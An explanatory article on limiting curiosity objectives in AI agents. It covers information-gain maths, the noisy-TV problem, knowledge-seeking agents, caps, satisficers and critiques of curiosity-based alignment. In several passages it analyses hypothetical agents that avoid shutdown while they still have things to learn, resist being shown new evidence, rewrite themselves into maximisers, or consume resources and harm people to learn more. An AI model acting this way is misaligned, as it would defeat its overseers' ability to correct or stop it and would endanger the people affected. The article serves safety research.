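# Capped, satiable and domain-restricted curiosity in AI agents

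## What a curiosity objective is and how it can be limited

In artificial intelligence, a curiosity objective is a reward or utility that an agent gets for learning, whether or not what it learns helps with a task or is useful to anyone. Researchers have built curiosity objectives into learning systems since the early 1990s, mainly because a system that looks for new information explores far better than one that moves at random.

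The same property worries people who work on AI safety. An agent that values learning without limit has a reason to keep learning even when this harms people, and a very capable agent could do a lot of harm. Several designs therefore cap the amount of information that counts, restrict curiosity to chosen questions, or end it once the agent has learned what it set out to learn. The agents include idealised Bayesian reasoners that exist only as mathematics, small programs that move around grids, and hypothetical general AIs modelled on the human brain.

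### Rewards and values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training makes the agent more likely to act in ways that bring more reward over time. The reward function is the code or circuit that computes this number from what happened. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) note in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* that in the standard framework, only the reward function shapes behaviour.

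Reward often comes late. A robot sent to fetch a cup may receive no reward until it delivers the cup, so it needs to estimate how well it is doing in the meantime. It can do this with a value function, a learned prediction of how much reward will follow from a given situation or plan. Keller and colleagues' agents plan by imagining 15 steps ahead and adding up the rewards they predict, then use the value function to estimate the reward after the last step.

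Programmers can write a limit on curiosity directly into the reward function. But a learned value function guides the agent's choices, so a general learner might not keep a limit that exists only in its reward.

A curiosity objective usually enters as an extra term in the reward. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, trained simulated robots on

total reward = task reward + η × information gain

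where η (eta) is a number that sets how strongly the agent explores. In one of their tasks a small car earned its only reward by escaping from a valley. Agents that explored by adding random jitter to their movements almost never reached the goal in tasks of this sort, and the curiosity term improved results considerably.

More recent experiments had similar results. Keller and colleagues let agents explore with no task reward, under 24 different internal objectives, and then tested what the agents had learned. Curiosity objectives did best overall. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, an agent that had explored freely for five million steps under the best of these objectives scored 15.8 after half a million steps of practice. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same amount of practice. Limiting curiosity may well reduce how much an agent learns, and Steven Byrnes,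 a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks that a general AI would probably need the drive early in its training.

### Entropy and information gain

For example, an agent that looks after a greenhouse might have to find which one of eight irrigation valves is leaking, when each is equally likely to be the faulty one. There are also many things about the building that the agent doesn't know and that have nothing to do with the leak, such as what is in the locked storeroom, how old the lamps are, and what the staff talk about at lunch. A screen on one wall shows random noise.

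Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a set of beliefs. If the agent gives probability pᵢ to valve i, its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With eight valves, each with probability 1/8, this comes to 3 bits, which is the number of perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions needed to pick out one valve.

Suppose the agent shuts four valves and watches whether the dripping stops. Either result leaves four candidates, so entropy falls from 3 bits to 2. Two more tests that each halve the candidates find the leak. Shutting a single valve is a worse test. One time in eight, it finds the leak and removes all 3 bits. The other seven times, it leaves seven candidates and 2.81 bits, a fall of only 0.19. On average it removes about 0.54 bits, roughly half of the 1 bit that the four-valve test removes.

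Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If the probabilities were pᵢ before the observation and qᵢ after it, the gain is

D = Σ qᵢ log₂ (qᵢ / pᵢ)

Statisticians know this quantity as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the four-valve test it is exactly 1 bit, the same as the fall in entropy. The two are equal on average if the agent averages using its own probabilities, but they can differ for a single observation. For example, an agent that gives 90% to one valve and 10% to another has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If a surprising reading moves it to even odds, its entropy rises to 1 bit, yet the information gain is about 0.74 bits because its beliefs have changed a lot. Anyone limiting "information" has to decide which of these two measures to count.

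The agent can expect to gain at most 3 bits about the leak in total, however many tests it plans, because entropy cannot fall below zero. There is no such bound on what it can expect to learn about the rest of the building.

### Prediction error and the noisy TV

Exact information gain requires the agent to keep a full probability distribution over its possible models of the world. Houthooft and colleagues call this generally intractable for models as rich as neural networks, and they use an approximation. Many systems use something cheaper, a prediction-error bonus. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its mistake:

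r = ‖actual observation − predicted observation‖

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward of this kind in 1991. It works well where everything is predictable in principle, because the agent goes where its model predicts poorly, the model improves, and the reward disappears.

Rewarding prediction error fails with the greenhouse screen. Each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the best possible prediction is ½, which is wrong by ½ every time. The screen therefore keeps giving reward even after the agent has learned how the valves behave and they no longer give any. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) describes how an agent that maximises prediction error stays drawn to noise even after it has learned everything there is to learn. This happens because prediction error combines two kinds of uncertainty, which *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic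 Curiosity?* (2026) separates as epistemic (the agent could remove it by learning) and aleatoric (plain noise).

Information gain about how the world works does not have this fault. If the agent already knows that the pixels are fair coin flips, another frame doesn't change its beliefs about how the screen works, so the gain is zero. If it starts out suspecting a hidden pattern, it gains a little at first and then less and less. But this depends on the learning target, which is what the agent seeks information about. If the target includes the pictures themselves, the agent gains a full bit from every new pixel, and maximising information gain can also lead it to keep watching the screen.

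The prediction-error bonus can also be repaired. Schmidhuber's second proposal, also from 1991, was to reward the drop in error after the model learns from an observation, so an error that never drops brings little reward. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) trains a second network to estimate the error that will remain once the model has finished learning, and rewards the agent with the current error minus that estimate. For a noise pixel this is ½ − ½ = 0, while a valve the agent doesn't yet understand still gives a reward. In a small grid world with both learnable and random parts, this agent learned a more accurate model, and did so faster, than agents that used raw prediction error or visit counts. The setting was deliberately minimal, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) described robust exploration around noise as an open problem.

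Even if a fix made the agent ignore the screen completely, its curiosity would still be unlimited, because it could earn reward from the storeroom, the lamps and the staff.

### Why limit curiosity

One prominent proposal is to maximize curiosity rather than limit it. When Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in 2023, he said that the safest AI would be maximally curious and try to understand the universe, and that it would spare people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview in February 2026, he argued that an AI with this mission would rather watch humanity develop than be left with a lot of rocks. He again named truth-seeking and curiosity as the key to alignment in an October 2026 interview, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026).

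Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) replies to the original plan by arguing that finding people interesting is different from wanting them to do well. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, for example, but their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might learn all it can about happy people and move on, as scientists have done with colonies of happy rats. It might also decide that scanning everyone and running simulations takes fewer resources.

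Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI the right kind of curiosity. Rewarding it for curious-looking behaviour could produce any of several goals that look the same during training. One is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Another is to seek complexity in the information-theoretic sense, in which random noise is more complex than human beings. This is the noisy-TV problem again, in a far more capable agent.

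Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, also pressed Musk on whether something else might be more interesting than humans, including whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk answered that getting rid of humanity would only slightly increase the number of identical robots, and would lose all the information about where humanity was heading. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asks why the robots would have to be identical, since an AI that cared about variety could make them different. This seems right. Musk's argument works for an AI that must choose between people and rocks, but a maximiser compares people with everything else it could do with the same matter and energy. Even if people won that comparison, the argument doesn't establish how the AI would treat them.

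These arguments all concern an AI whose main goal is curiosity. Byrnes gives an example in which curiosity is only one motive among others. He imagines that he is in a burning house and an AI could save him. The AI cares about his welfare, but it is also very curious about what people say and do when they are on fire, so the two motives conflict.

Suppose the rescue is worth R to the AI, watching the fire provides g bits of information, and each bit is worth η. If the AI cannot do both, it watches whenever ηg is greater than R. With no limit on g, a sufficiently informative fire makes watching worth more than any fixed R. If the AI can earn credit for at most C bits, watching is worth at most ηC, so in theory a designer can ensure that the AI chooses the rescue by setting R above ηC. For this to work in practice, the AI's learned values would have to respect the same limit.

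### Three kinds of limit

The limits that designers have proposed come in three basic forms.

- A cap is a level beyond which further information adds nothing to reward or utility.
- A domain restriction is a rule that only information about chosen questions or subjects counts.
- A stopping condition is a test, such as remaining uncertainty below a threshold, after which curiosity is no longer rewarded.

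If the agent in the greenhouse has a cap of 3 bits on information of any kind, it has no reason to investigate the whole building. But it could use all 3 bits on the lamps and never look at a valve, because the cap limits only how much it learns, not which subject it learns about.

Restricting the agent's curiosity to the question "which valve leaks?" makes the lamps and the screen worthless to it. The storeroom is worthless too, unless it holds something relevant to the leak, such as a repair log. The restriction also limits what the agent can expect to learn to 3 bits, whereas a wider domain, such as "anything about plants", could keep an agent busy for a very long time.

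A stopping condition could end the agent's curiosity about the leak when entropy falls below 0.1 bits. The agent reaches that point when it is a little over 99% sure of one valve and spreads the remaining doubt evenly over the other seven. If the threshold were zero and the pressure gauge were slightly unreliable, the agent's curiosity would never end, because entropy would never reach exactly zero. A designer can also combine these limits, for example by restricting the agent to the leak and stopping it at 0.1 bits.

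All three are limits on what the agent values. A designer can instead limit what the agent may do or what resources it may use, for example by barring it from the storeroom, allowing at most an hour of tests, or requiring a human's approval before it shuts off the water. The two kinds of limit are easy to confuse, but neither can replace the other. An agent that cares only about the leak has no interest in the staff's conversations, but if its methods are unrestricted, it may still flood half the greenhouse to raise its confidence from 98% to 99%. A lock on the storeroom keeps out an agent with unlimited curiosity for now, but the agent would still gain by getting the door open.

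Alexander comes close to this distinction when he compares two ways of getting a curious AI. Musk could build an AI that follows orders and order it to be curious. If it started vivisecting people, he could tell it to stop, and it would. Alexander worries that an AI with curiosity as its basic goal would have no reason to obey.

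## An agent that seeks only knowledge and can run out of it

Curiosity is easiest to study in an agent that has no other goal. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent that gets no reward from a teacher and tries only to explore its whole world as well as possible. It is halfway between two older theoretical ideals, Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction predicts data by weighing every computable explanation for them. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses the same method to choose the actions that bring the most reward.

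*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) presents KL-KSA, a Kullback–Leibler knowledge-seeking agent for worlds that contain randomness. Its curiosity isn't capped or restricted to any subject. It can still have a natural limit, because an agent that starts with a finite amount of uncertainty can expect to remove only that much.

### How KL-KSA chooses what to do

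KL-KSA's hypotheses are whole environments. Each one is a rule that gives the probability of every possible observation, whatever the agent has seen and done so far. The agent works with any countable list of hypotheses and any prior (the probabilities it starts with), but its designers were most interested in the list of all environments that a computer program could simulate. The usual prior for this list, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, is

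w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces environment ν. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. The agent therefore favours simple worlds but doesn't rule out any computable one.

After each observation the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and its utility is the resulting fall in entropy. The value of a plan π is the information it should bring:

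V(π) = Σ w(ν) × KL(ν^π ‖ ξ^π)

Here ν^π gives the probabilities of what the agent would observe if it followed π and ν were true, and ξ^π is the average of these probabilities across all hypotheses, weighted by w. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A plan scores well when the hypotheses predict different observations.

In the greenhouse, each of the eight hypotheses about the leak predicts the result of the four-valve test with certainty, while the average of their predictions gives even odds, so each hypothesis diverges from the average by 1 bit. If all eight model the noisy screen as fair coin flips, their predictions match the average and the divergence is zero.

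Two related agents seek improbable observations instead. If ξ(e) is the probability that the agent gave to observation e, the Shannon agent's utility is −log₂ ξ(e) and the Square agent's is −ξ(e). In a world without randomness, an observation can be improbable only because the agent doesn't yet know which world it is in, so both agents behave like knowledge-seekers. But when there is a noisy screen, the Shannon agent gets one bit of utility from every new pixel, forever.

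The agent also needs a rule for how far ahead to count gains. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives it a finite lifetime. An agent with 16 possible observations can expect to gain at most 4 bits per step, so a lifetime of 100 steps is worth at most 400 bits. Another option is to discount later gains. If each step counts for 99% as much as the one before it, the weights add up to 100 and the ceiling is again 400 bits. But this kind of ceiling never uses up the agent's curiosity, because tomorrow's plan can also be worth 400 bits.

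### What the agent learns and avoids

According to Leike and Hutter, the original papers proved that for both the entropy-seeking agent and KL-KSA, the value of the agent's behaviour converges to the best possible value in deterministic computable worlds. KL-KSA also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. AIXI generally does not, because an agent that maximises reward may settle into a habit and never discover what the alternatives would have brought.

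*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) notes that the prediction result requires assumptions about the prior and the horizon, and that it covers only the alternatives still open to the agent. If a door has locked behind the agent, for example, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn what was on the other side.

Orseau and colleagues also showed that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent that seeks only knowledge has reason to avoid a trap because it could learn nothing more there and could not leave. But an experiment that ruins the greenhouse is not a trap in this sense if the agent can still learn from the ruins. A permanent shutdown would be a trap, so an agent of this kind has a reason to avoid being switched off while it still has something to learn.

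No computer can run the ideal agent. Leike and Hutter proved that a program can approximate a nearly optimal version in the limit, which means its answers eventually become right, but nobody can tell when they have.

### Why the total is limited

Let H₀ be the entropy of the agent's prior and Hₜ the entropy of its beliefs after t observations. Its utility at step t is Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ. Over T steps this adds up to

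(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_{T−1} − H_T) = H₀ − H_T

because all the terms in between cancel. Entropy cannot be negative, so the total is at most H₀.

The agent doesn't know in advance what it will observe, so it averages H₀ − H_T over all the histories that it considers possible. The result is the mutual information between the environment and the history, which measures how much the history is expected to reveal about the environment:

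expected total = I(environment; history) = H₀ − E[H_T] ≤ H₀

In the valve question, H₀ is 3 bits, and the agent can gain all 3 with three tests that each halve the candidates. If it tests the valves one at a time, it may need seven tests, but the expected gains still add up to exactly 3 bits. It cannot gain more by learning slowly or by repeating a test whose result it already knows.

The two plans are therefore worth the same without a discount. If each test counts for 90% as much as the one before, halving is worth 2.71 bits and testing one valve at a time is worth 2.34, so the agent chooses halving.

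The limit applies to how much information the agent can expect to gain, not to how much effort it can put in. With the unreliable pressure gauge, it could run tests forever and still expect to gain no more than 3 bits in total.

The limit holds in every run only if the designer measures information by the fall in entropy. If an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that one valve is leaking and a 10% chance that it is the other, its entropy can fall by at most 0.47 bits. But if it finds that the unlikely valve is leaking, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones is 3.32 bits.

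### Where the limit fails to help

With Solomonoff's prior there is no limit, because its entropy is infinite. *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (2008) proves this for priors of this type over finite binary strings. Up to constant factors, all the strings of length n together have a probability of at least 1/(n (log n)²), and most of them take about n bits or more to identify. They therefore add at least about 1/(log n)² bits to the entropy, and the sum of this over all n is infinite. The same holds for environments, since for every string there is an environment that displays it and then goes blank.

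*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, notes that the value of a plan may not converge over an infinite lifetime unless the agent discounts the future or has a prior with finite entropy. KL-KSA can use such a prior because it works with any prior. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use one for Inq, a descendant of KL-KSA that also seeks reward. They make the prior proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)), where any ε above zero penalises complex environments enough to make the entropy finite.

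A finite total can still be enormous. Suppose an agent is uncertain about one private yes-or-no fact for each of eight billion people, and the facts are independent with even odds. The agent's uncertainty has an entropy of eight billion bits, and it would have to investigate everyone on Earth to learn all the facts.

The limit can also grow as the agent learns. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that a locked storeroom is empty, and otherwise expects to find a thousand switches, each equally likely to be up or down. The entropy of these beliefs is only 1.01 bits, because the switches are so unlikely to be there. If the agent opens the door and finds them, its entropy jumps to 1,000 bits. Its total gain over the whole history still cannot exceed 1.01 bits, since the jump counts as a large loss, but that loss is in the past and the agent now chooses between plans worth up to 1,000 bits. In general,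 according to Leike's thesis, the value of information-seeking can rise or fall by any amount in one step.

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the prior's entropy as a safety limit. If a designer gave the agent a second motive and made a rescue worth slightly more than 1.01 bits, the agent would choose the rescue before the door opened but not afterwards. The limit is dependable when the agent starts with equal probabilities over a finite list of hypotheses, as it does with the valves. Entropy then starts at its maximum, so no observation can raise it. Solomonoff-style priors lack this guarantee because they put most of their weight on simple worlds. If the real world is complex, the agent can expect to learn little at first and then keep finding more to learn.

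A pure knowledge-seeker doesn't become gentler as it runs out of things to learn. If only a thousandth of a bit of information remains, the agent still values gaining it above everything else, because everything else has zero value to it. Once nothing remains to learn, it is indifferent between all its actions, including harmful ones.

The same limit is more useful to an agent that has another goal. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which Leike and Hutter describe, explores like KL-KSA when the information available exceeds a threshold and otherwise seeks reward like AIXI. The threshold falls over time, but the share of steps spent exploring still shrinks towards zero. Inq's exploration also declines towards zero, and Cohen and colleagues' proof relies on the fact that a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn.

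### Gridworld experiments

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared KL-KSA with the Shannon and Square agents in AIXIjs, a program that runs simplified versions of these agents in a web browser. The world was a 10 × 10 maze. At each step an agent could move in one of four directions or stay still, and could see only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. The knowledge-seeking agents got no utility from the reward, but receiving it revealed where the dispenser was.

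The agents planned six steps ahead by sampling 600 possible futures, with a discount of 0.99 per step. The researchers measured how much of the maze each agent explored, averaged over 50 runs. They tried two sets of hypotheses.

In the smaller set, the agent knew the maze's layout but not which of 100 equally likely tiles held the dispenser, an uncertainty of 6.64 bits. A single payout revealed the location, after which KL-KSA had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. The Shannon and Square agents stayed at the dispenser because its payouts were the only thing they still couldn't predict. KL-KSA explored slightly more of the maze than they did, but only because of its random wandering.

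In the larger set, the agents didn't know the layout and treated each tile separately, as a possible wall, empty space or dispenser with an unknown payout rate. All three explored more than before, and KL-KSA beat the other two by a considerable margin. In one run, KL-KSA found the dispenser soon after step 36, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

In *AIXIJS*, the master's thesis behind this work, Aslanides (2016) directly tested how noise affected the agents. The Shannon and Square agents got "hooked on noise" and stopped exploring, while KL-KSA explored normally. In another run, KL-KSA had visited every reachable tile well before step 200 and was still gaining information at that point.

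The agent kept learning because it was still refining its estimates of the payout rates. A payout rate can be any number between 0 and 1, and an agent that starts with its beliefs spread smoothly over this range can never finish learning the rate. After many visits to a tile, the total information gained grows like half the logarithm of the number of visits. Going from 100 visits to 10,000 brings about 3.3 more bits, and so does going from 10,000 to a million. KL-KSA therefore ran out of things to learn in one version of this small maze but could never have done so in the other. The maze was the same in both versions, but the set of hypotheses was different. A general learner that forms its own hypotheses may not keep to a finite set chosen by its designer.

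### Why a curious agent can still explore badly

Even when the total is finite, maximising it may not lead to good exploration. Viteri and colleagues study intrinsic rewards, which an agent gets for its experience rather than for a task. They compare policies (rules for choosing actions) by the evidence each one collects. One policy explores at least as well as another if its records are enough to convincingly imitate the records the other would have collected. The same imitation procedure must work in every possible world, and it may use random numbers but no information about which world is real beyond the first policy's records.

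Their counterexample is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. In play mode, the display stays on and responds to button presses with random digits and colours, following a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

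Inspection is clearly better for learning. The records of an agent that inspected can replace those of an agent that played, because the display follows a known rule that a random number generator can imitate. The reverse isn't possible, because after any finite silence the alarm might still ring later.

Agents with several standard objectives nevertheless choose play. The Shannon and Square agents do so at every discount rate because the display stays unpredictable. An agent given a bonus for rarely seen observations does so whenever it counts rewards over at least 64 steps. Empowerment, which rewards an agent for being able to influence what it observes, also favours play because the display responds to the buttons.

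Information gain fails in a subtler way. The agent gives a probability of one half to an alarm that never rings, a quarter to one that rings at the first opportunity, an eighth to one that rings at the second, and so on. The entropy of this prior is 2 bits. Inspecting gives the agent 1 bit at once and, on average, 1 more when it learns the delay. An agent that chooses play instead learns by waiting. After ten silent opportunities, it gives a later alarm a probability of only 1 in 1,025, and its uncertainty keeps shrinking towards zero. Over an infinite lifetime without discounting, it also expects to gain 2 bits. Every policy has the same expected total, so an agent that maximises information gain has no reason to inspect.

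This is the same cancellation that made the two ways of testing valves equal. The failure is only a tie, and it disappears if the agent discounts the future or plans over a finite lifetime. The agent then inspects because that gives it the information sooner. Viteri and colleagues also prove that no such tie can occur with a finite list of worlds, each with some prior probability. In that case, a policy that explores strictly better always has a higher total information gain.

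Other ways of rewarding changes in belief do worse because their terms don't cancel. One of them adds up the absolute changes in all the probabilities. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can learn four fair bits at once, or learn three of them one by one and never learn the fourth. Learning all four at once changes its probabilities by a total of 1.875, while learning three in stages changes them by 1 each time, for a total of 3, so an agent rewarded this way chooses the three bits. Information gain correctly favors learning all four, by 4 bits to 3. A designer who replaces information gain with a measure that is easier to compute may also lose the ceiling set by the prior's entropy.

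Discounting breaks the tie in the alarm example, but it also creates a safety problem. An agent that prefers information sooner has a reason to choose the fastest test, even if a slower one would disturb people less and eventually yield just as much information.

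## A cap on the total information an agent is rewarded for

The entropy of an agent's prior can limit how much it expects to learn, but that limit may be too high to protect anyone and can rise as the agent learns. A designer can instead choose a cap, such as the 3-bit one in the greenhouse.

### Three designs

Let G be the total information an agent gains and C the cap. A designer can build the cap in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse.

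- A capped maximiser has a utility of min(G, C), which means the smaller of the two numbers. It chooses the plan with the highest expected value of min(G, C).
- A satisficer accepts any plan for which this expected value reaches a threshold T. It has no preference among the plans that pass.
- A capped bonus pays the agent for each gain as it happens and stops once the payments add up to C.

Suppose the cap is 3 bits and the agent has two plans. The cheap plan has a 90% chance of gaining 3 bits and otherwise gains nothing. The expensive plan has a 99% chance but uses a thousand times as much water. Their expected values are

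0.90 × 3 = 2.70 bits and 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 bits

The capped maximiser chooses the plan that uses more water, because its utility doesn't include water. A satisficer with a threshold of 2.5 accepts either plan. At 2.8 it would accept only the plan that uses more water, and at 3 it would reject both, since neither is certain to work. The threshold therefore has to be some way below the cap.

An agent with a capped bonus also chooses the resource-intensive plan. If information gains are never negative and the agent doesn't discount the future, its bonuses always add up to min(G, C), where G is the total information gained and C is the cap. At the start, it therefore has the same objective as the capped maximiser.

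The code has to limit the agent's last reward to what remains under the cap. With a cap of 3 bits, an agent that has already been rewarded for 2.9 should be rewarded for only 0.1 more. If the code only checks whether the agent has reached the cap, the agent can run one enormous experiment, gain a thousand bits in a single step and be rewarded for all of them. It would even have a reason to save its largest experiment for last. The code also has to subtract reward when the agent loses information. Otherwise an agent whose confidence goes up, down and up again is rewarded twice for learning the same thing.

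All of these caps limit the agent's reward for learning without limiting how much it learns. A plan to answer the question with three tests gets the same score as a plan to answer it by recording everyone in the city, if both are equally likely to work.

The cap still removes one important danger, the incentive to gamble on long shots. Without a cap, an agent would give up a plan that works 99% of the time for a 1% chance of gaining more than 297 bits. With the cap, it would switch only to a more reliable plan. Seizing control of a city is a risky way to find a leaking valve, so a capped agent of moderate ability would probably not try it. This protection weakens as the agent becomes more capable, because drastic plans may then also be the most reliable.

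As in the burning-house example, the cap also makes it easier for other motives to outweigh curiosity. The expensive plan is better by only 0.27 bits, so the agent will choose the cheap plan if it has any objection to the expensive one that outweighs this difference.

### Over-verification

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an agent with a limited goal may still want unlimited resources. John Danaher sets out the argument in an article for the IEET (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies). Suppose someone tells a very capable AI to make at least a million paperclips, and it does. If it reasons by Bayes' rule, it never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, for example by miscounting. Making more paperclips lowers this probability slightly, and so does building a huge computer to look for mistakes. If the AI values nothing else,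 even a tiny reduction in that probability is worth any amount of resources.

*Superintelligence 12* (Grace, 2014), notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives a version of the paperclip example in which the AI has to make only ten. Once it has apparently made them, it always does better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping. Bostrom's example closest to curiosity is an AI that has to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics, and turns the solar system into a computer to do it.

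The argument depends on the agent not having to give up anything it wants in order to check. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him pursue his goals, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the time it would take is worth more to him than the money. Some people reply that a superintelligence would have to give up very little to get resources. Gallow answers that what counts as giving something up depends on what the agent wants, so this reply already assumes something about its desires. This is a good objection to Bostrom's argument as a prediction about AI in general, but it doesn't apply to an agent whose only motive is capped curiosity, because its designer has given it no other motive that checking could interfere with.

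A curious agent can also over-verify. Suppose it wants to know whether a valve is leaking, thinks the odds are even, and has a gauge that is wrong 10% of the time. Each reading that agrees with the earlier ones multiplies the odds of that answer by nine.

| Agreeing readings | Confidence | Entropy left (bits) | Expected gain from the next reading (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.531 |
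| 1 | 90% | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.095 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 99.86% | 0.015 | 0.0035 |

An agent with a cap of 1 bit would always have a reason to read the gauge again, because the next reading always has some value. But if each reading carried a small penalty, equal to the reward for 0.01 bits, the agent would stop after three readings that agreed.

A lower cap might also be enough. With a cap of 0.9 bits, the agent reaches it after two agreeing readings, when its entropy has fallen by 0.905 bits. Bostrom's agent would keep checking at this point, but it's less clear that a curious agent would. Bostrom's argument is about goals in the outside world, such as paperclips, so applying it to an agent's own beliefs is an inference, not a published result.

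Unlike the paperclip maker's utility, the curious agent's utility depends on its own uncertainty, which it can calculate from its probabilities. It earns its 0.9 bits even if it is wrong about the valve, which happens about one time in 82 when two readings agree. Bostrom's argument requires a remaining chance of failure that more checking could reduce, and here there is none. An agent rewarded for giving the correct answer would be in the same position as the paperclip maker, because more checking could always raise its chance of being correct.

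This seems to be a real advantage of capping information, but only if the cap is lower than the agent's initial uncertainty and the agent knows its own beliefs. Most practical systems only estimate information gain, and an agent that doubts its estimate has a reason to check its arithmetic and memory, perhaps with a larger computer. If the cap applies to everything the agent has learned since it was switched on, it also needs a reliable record of what it believed then. Bostrom's argument could then apply to these internal facts instead of the paperclips.

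If utility is calculated from the agent's beliefs at the end of its life, an agent that has reached its cap has a reason to avoid further evidence. After two agreeing readings, there is an 11% chance that the next one will disagree, which would lower the agent's confidence back to 90% and its utility from 0.9 to 0.53. On average, another reading would lower its utility to 0.86, so the agent would prefer not to look and might try to stop people from showing it the gauge. A capped bonus that is never taken back avoids this, but it brings back the problem of rewarding the agent twice for the same knowledge.

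An agent that can edit its own beliefs could also become certain more easily, by setting the probability of a leak to 100% without reading the gauge. Its utility would count this as a full bit, unless the designer also specifies that only changes caused by evidence count.

### Satisficers and maximisers

If maximising causes over-verification, an agent that accepts "good enough" should be safer. According to *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018), a satisficing agent is usually defined as one that explores until some action is worth more than a set level, then stops searching and keeps choosing that action. This rule determines when the search ends but hardly limits what the agent will find. With a threshold of 2.5 bits, the plan that uses few resources and the plan that uses many are both good enough, and the agent may choose whichever it thinks of first.

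Bostrom objects that an AI that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success is not guaranteed to pick a method that seems sensible to people. The first plan it thinks of might be to make success as probable as possible, which would pass because its chance of success is above 95%.

The safety researcher Stuart Armstrong went further. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that wants an expected nine paperclips and is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. If the agent can rewrite its own code, one easy way to reach its target is to turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so in general

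E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer for U exists)

There are exceptions, such as a world in which others punish maximisers. But when the task is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite itself, doing so is the easier way to succeed. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers rule out every version of this trick.

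Several commenters replied that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser would be enough to satisfy the agent, while staying as it is might not be. If staying were enough, the agent would be content to do nothing forever. Another commenter asked why an agent below its threshold would need new code when it could make the decisions a maximiser would make.

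A commenter called BruceyB found a case in which the rewriting is necessary. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. Sally knows that she will accept the nine, because nine is good enough. Her expected total is therefore

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

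which is below her target. If she becomes a maximiser before the toss, she will hold out for ten, and her expected total rises to exactly nine. She therefore rewrites herself.

Sally runs into trouble because she judges each decision separately. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she would choose to hold out for ten and would not need new code. Armstrong accepted this but pointed out that she would then behave like a maximiser. She would still differ from a maximiser whenever several strategies passed the threshold, because she could use some other rule to choose between them.

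Another objection was that Armstrong had defined the satisficer badly. His agent's goal is min(E[paperclips], 9), which caps the expected number. It would be satisfied by a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is ten. An agent that maximises E[min(paperclips, 9)] would reject this gamble and make nine. It would also have no reason to rewrite itself on the game show, because ten paperclips are worth no more to it than nine. Armstrong replied that this agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function, and the two sides agreed that the remaining dispute was about words.

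It matters whether a designer caps the information gained or its expected value. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of yielding 1,000 bits and otherwise yields nothing. Its expected gain is 10 bits, so it earns the full reward if the designer caps the expectation at 3 bits. If the designer caps the information at 3 bits and then takes the expectation, the plan is worth only 0.03 bits. Capping the information first also limits the damage if Armstrong is right that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser. A satisficer for uncapped information would then have unlimited curiosity, whereas a satisficer for min(G, 3), where G is the information gained in bits, would become a capped maximiser. Neither is safe, but the capped maximiser is clearly better.

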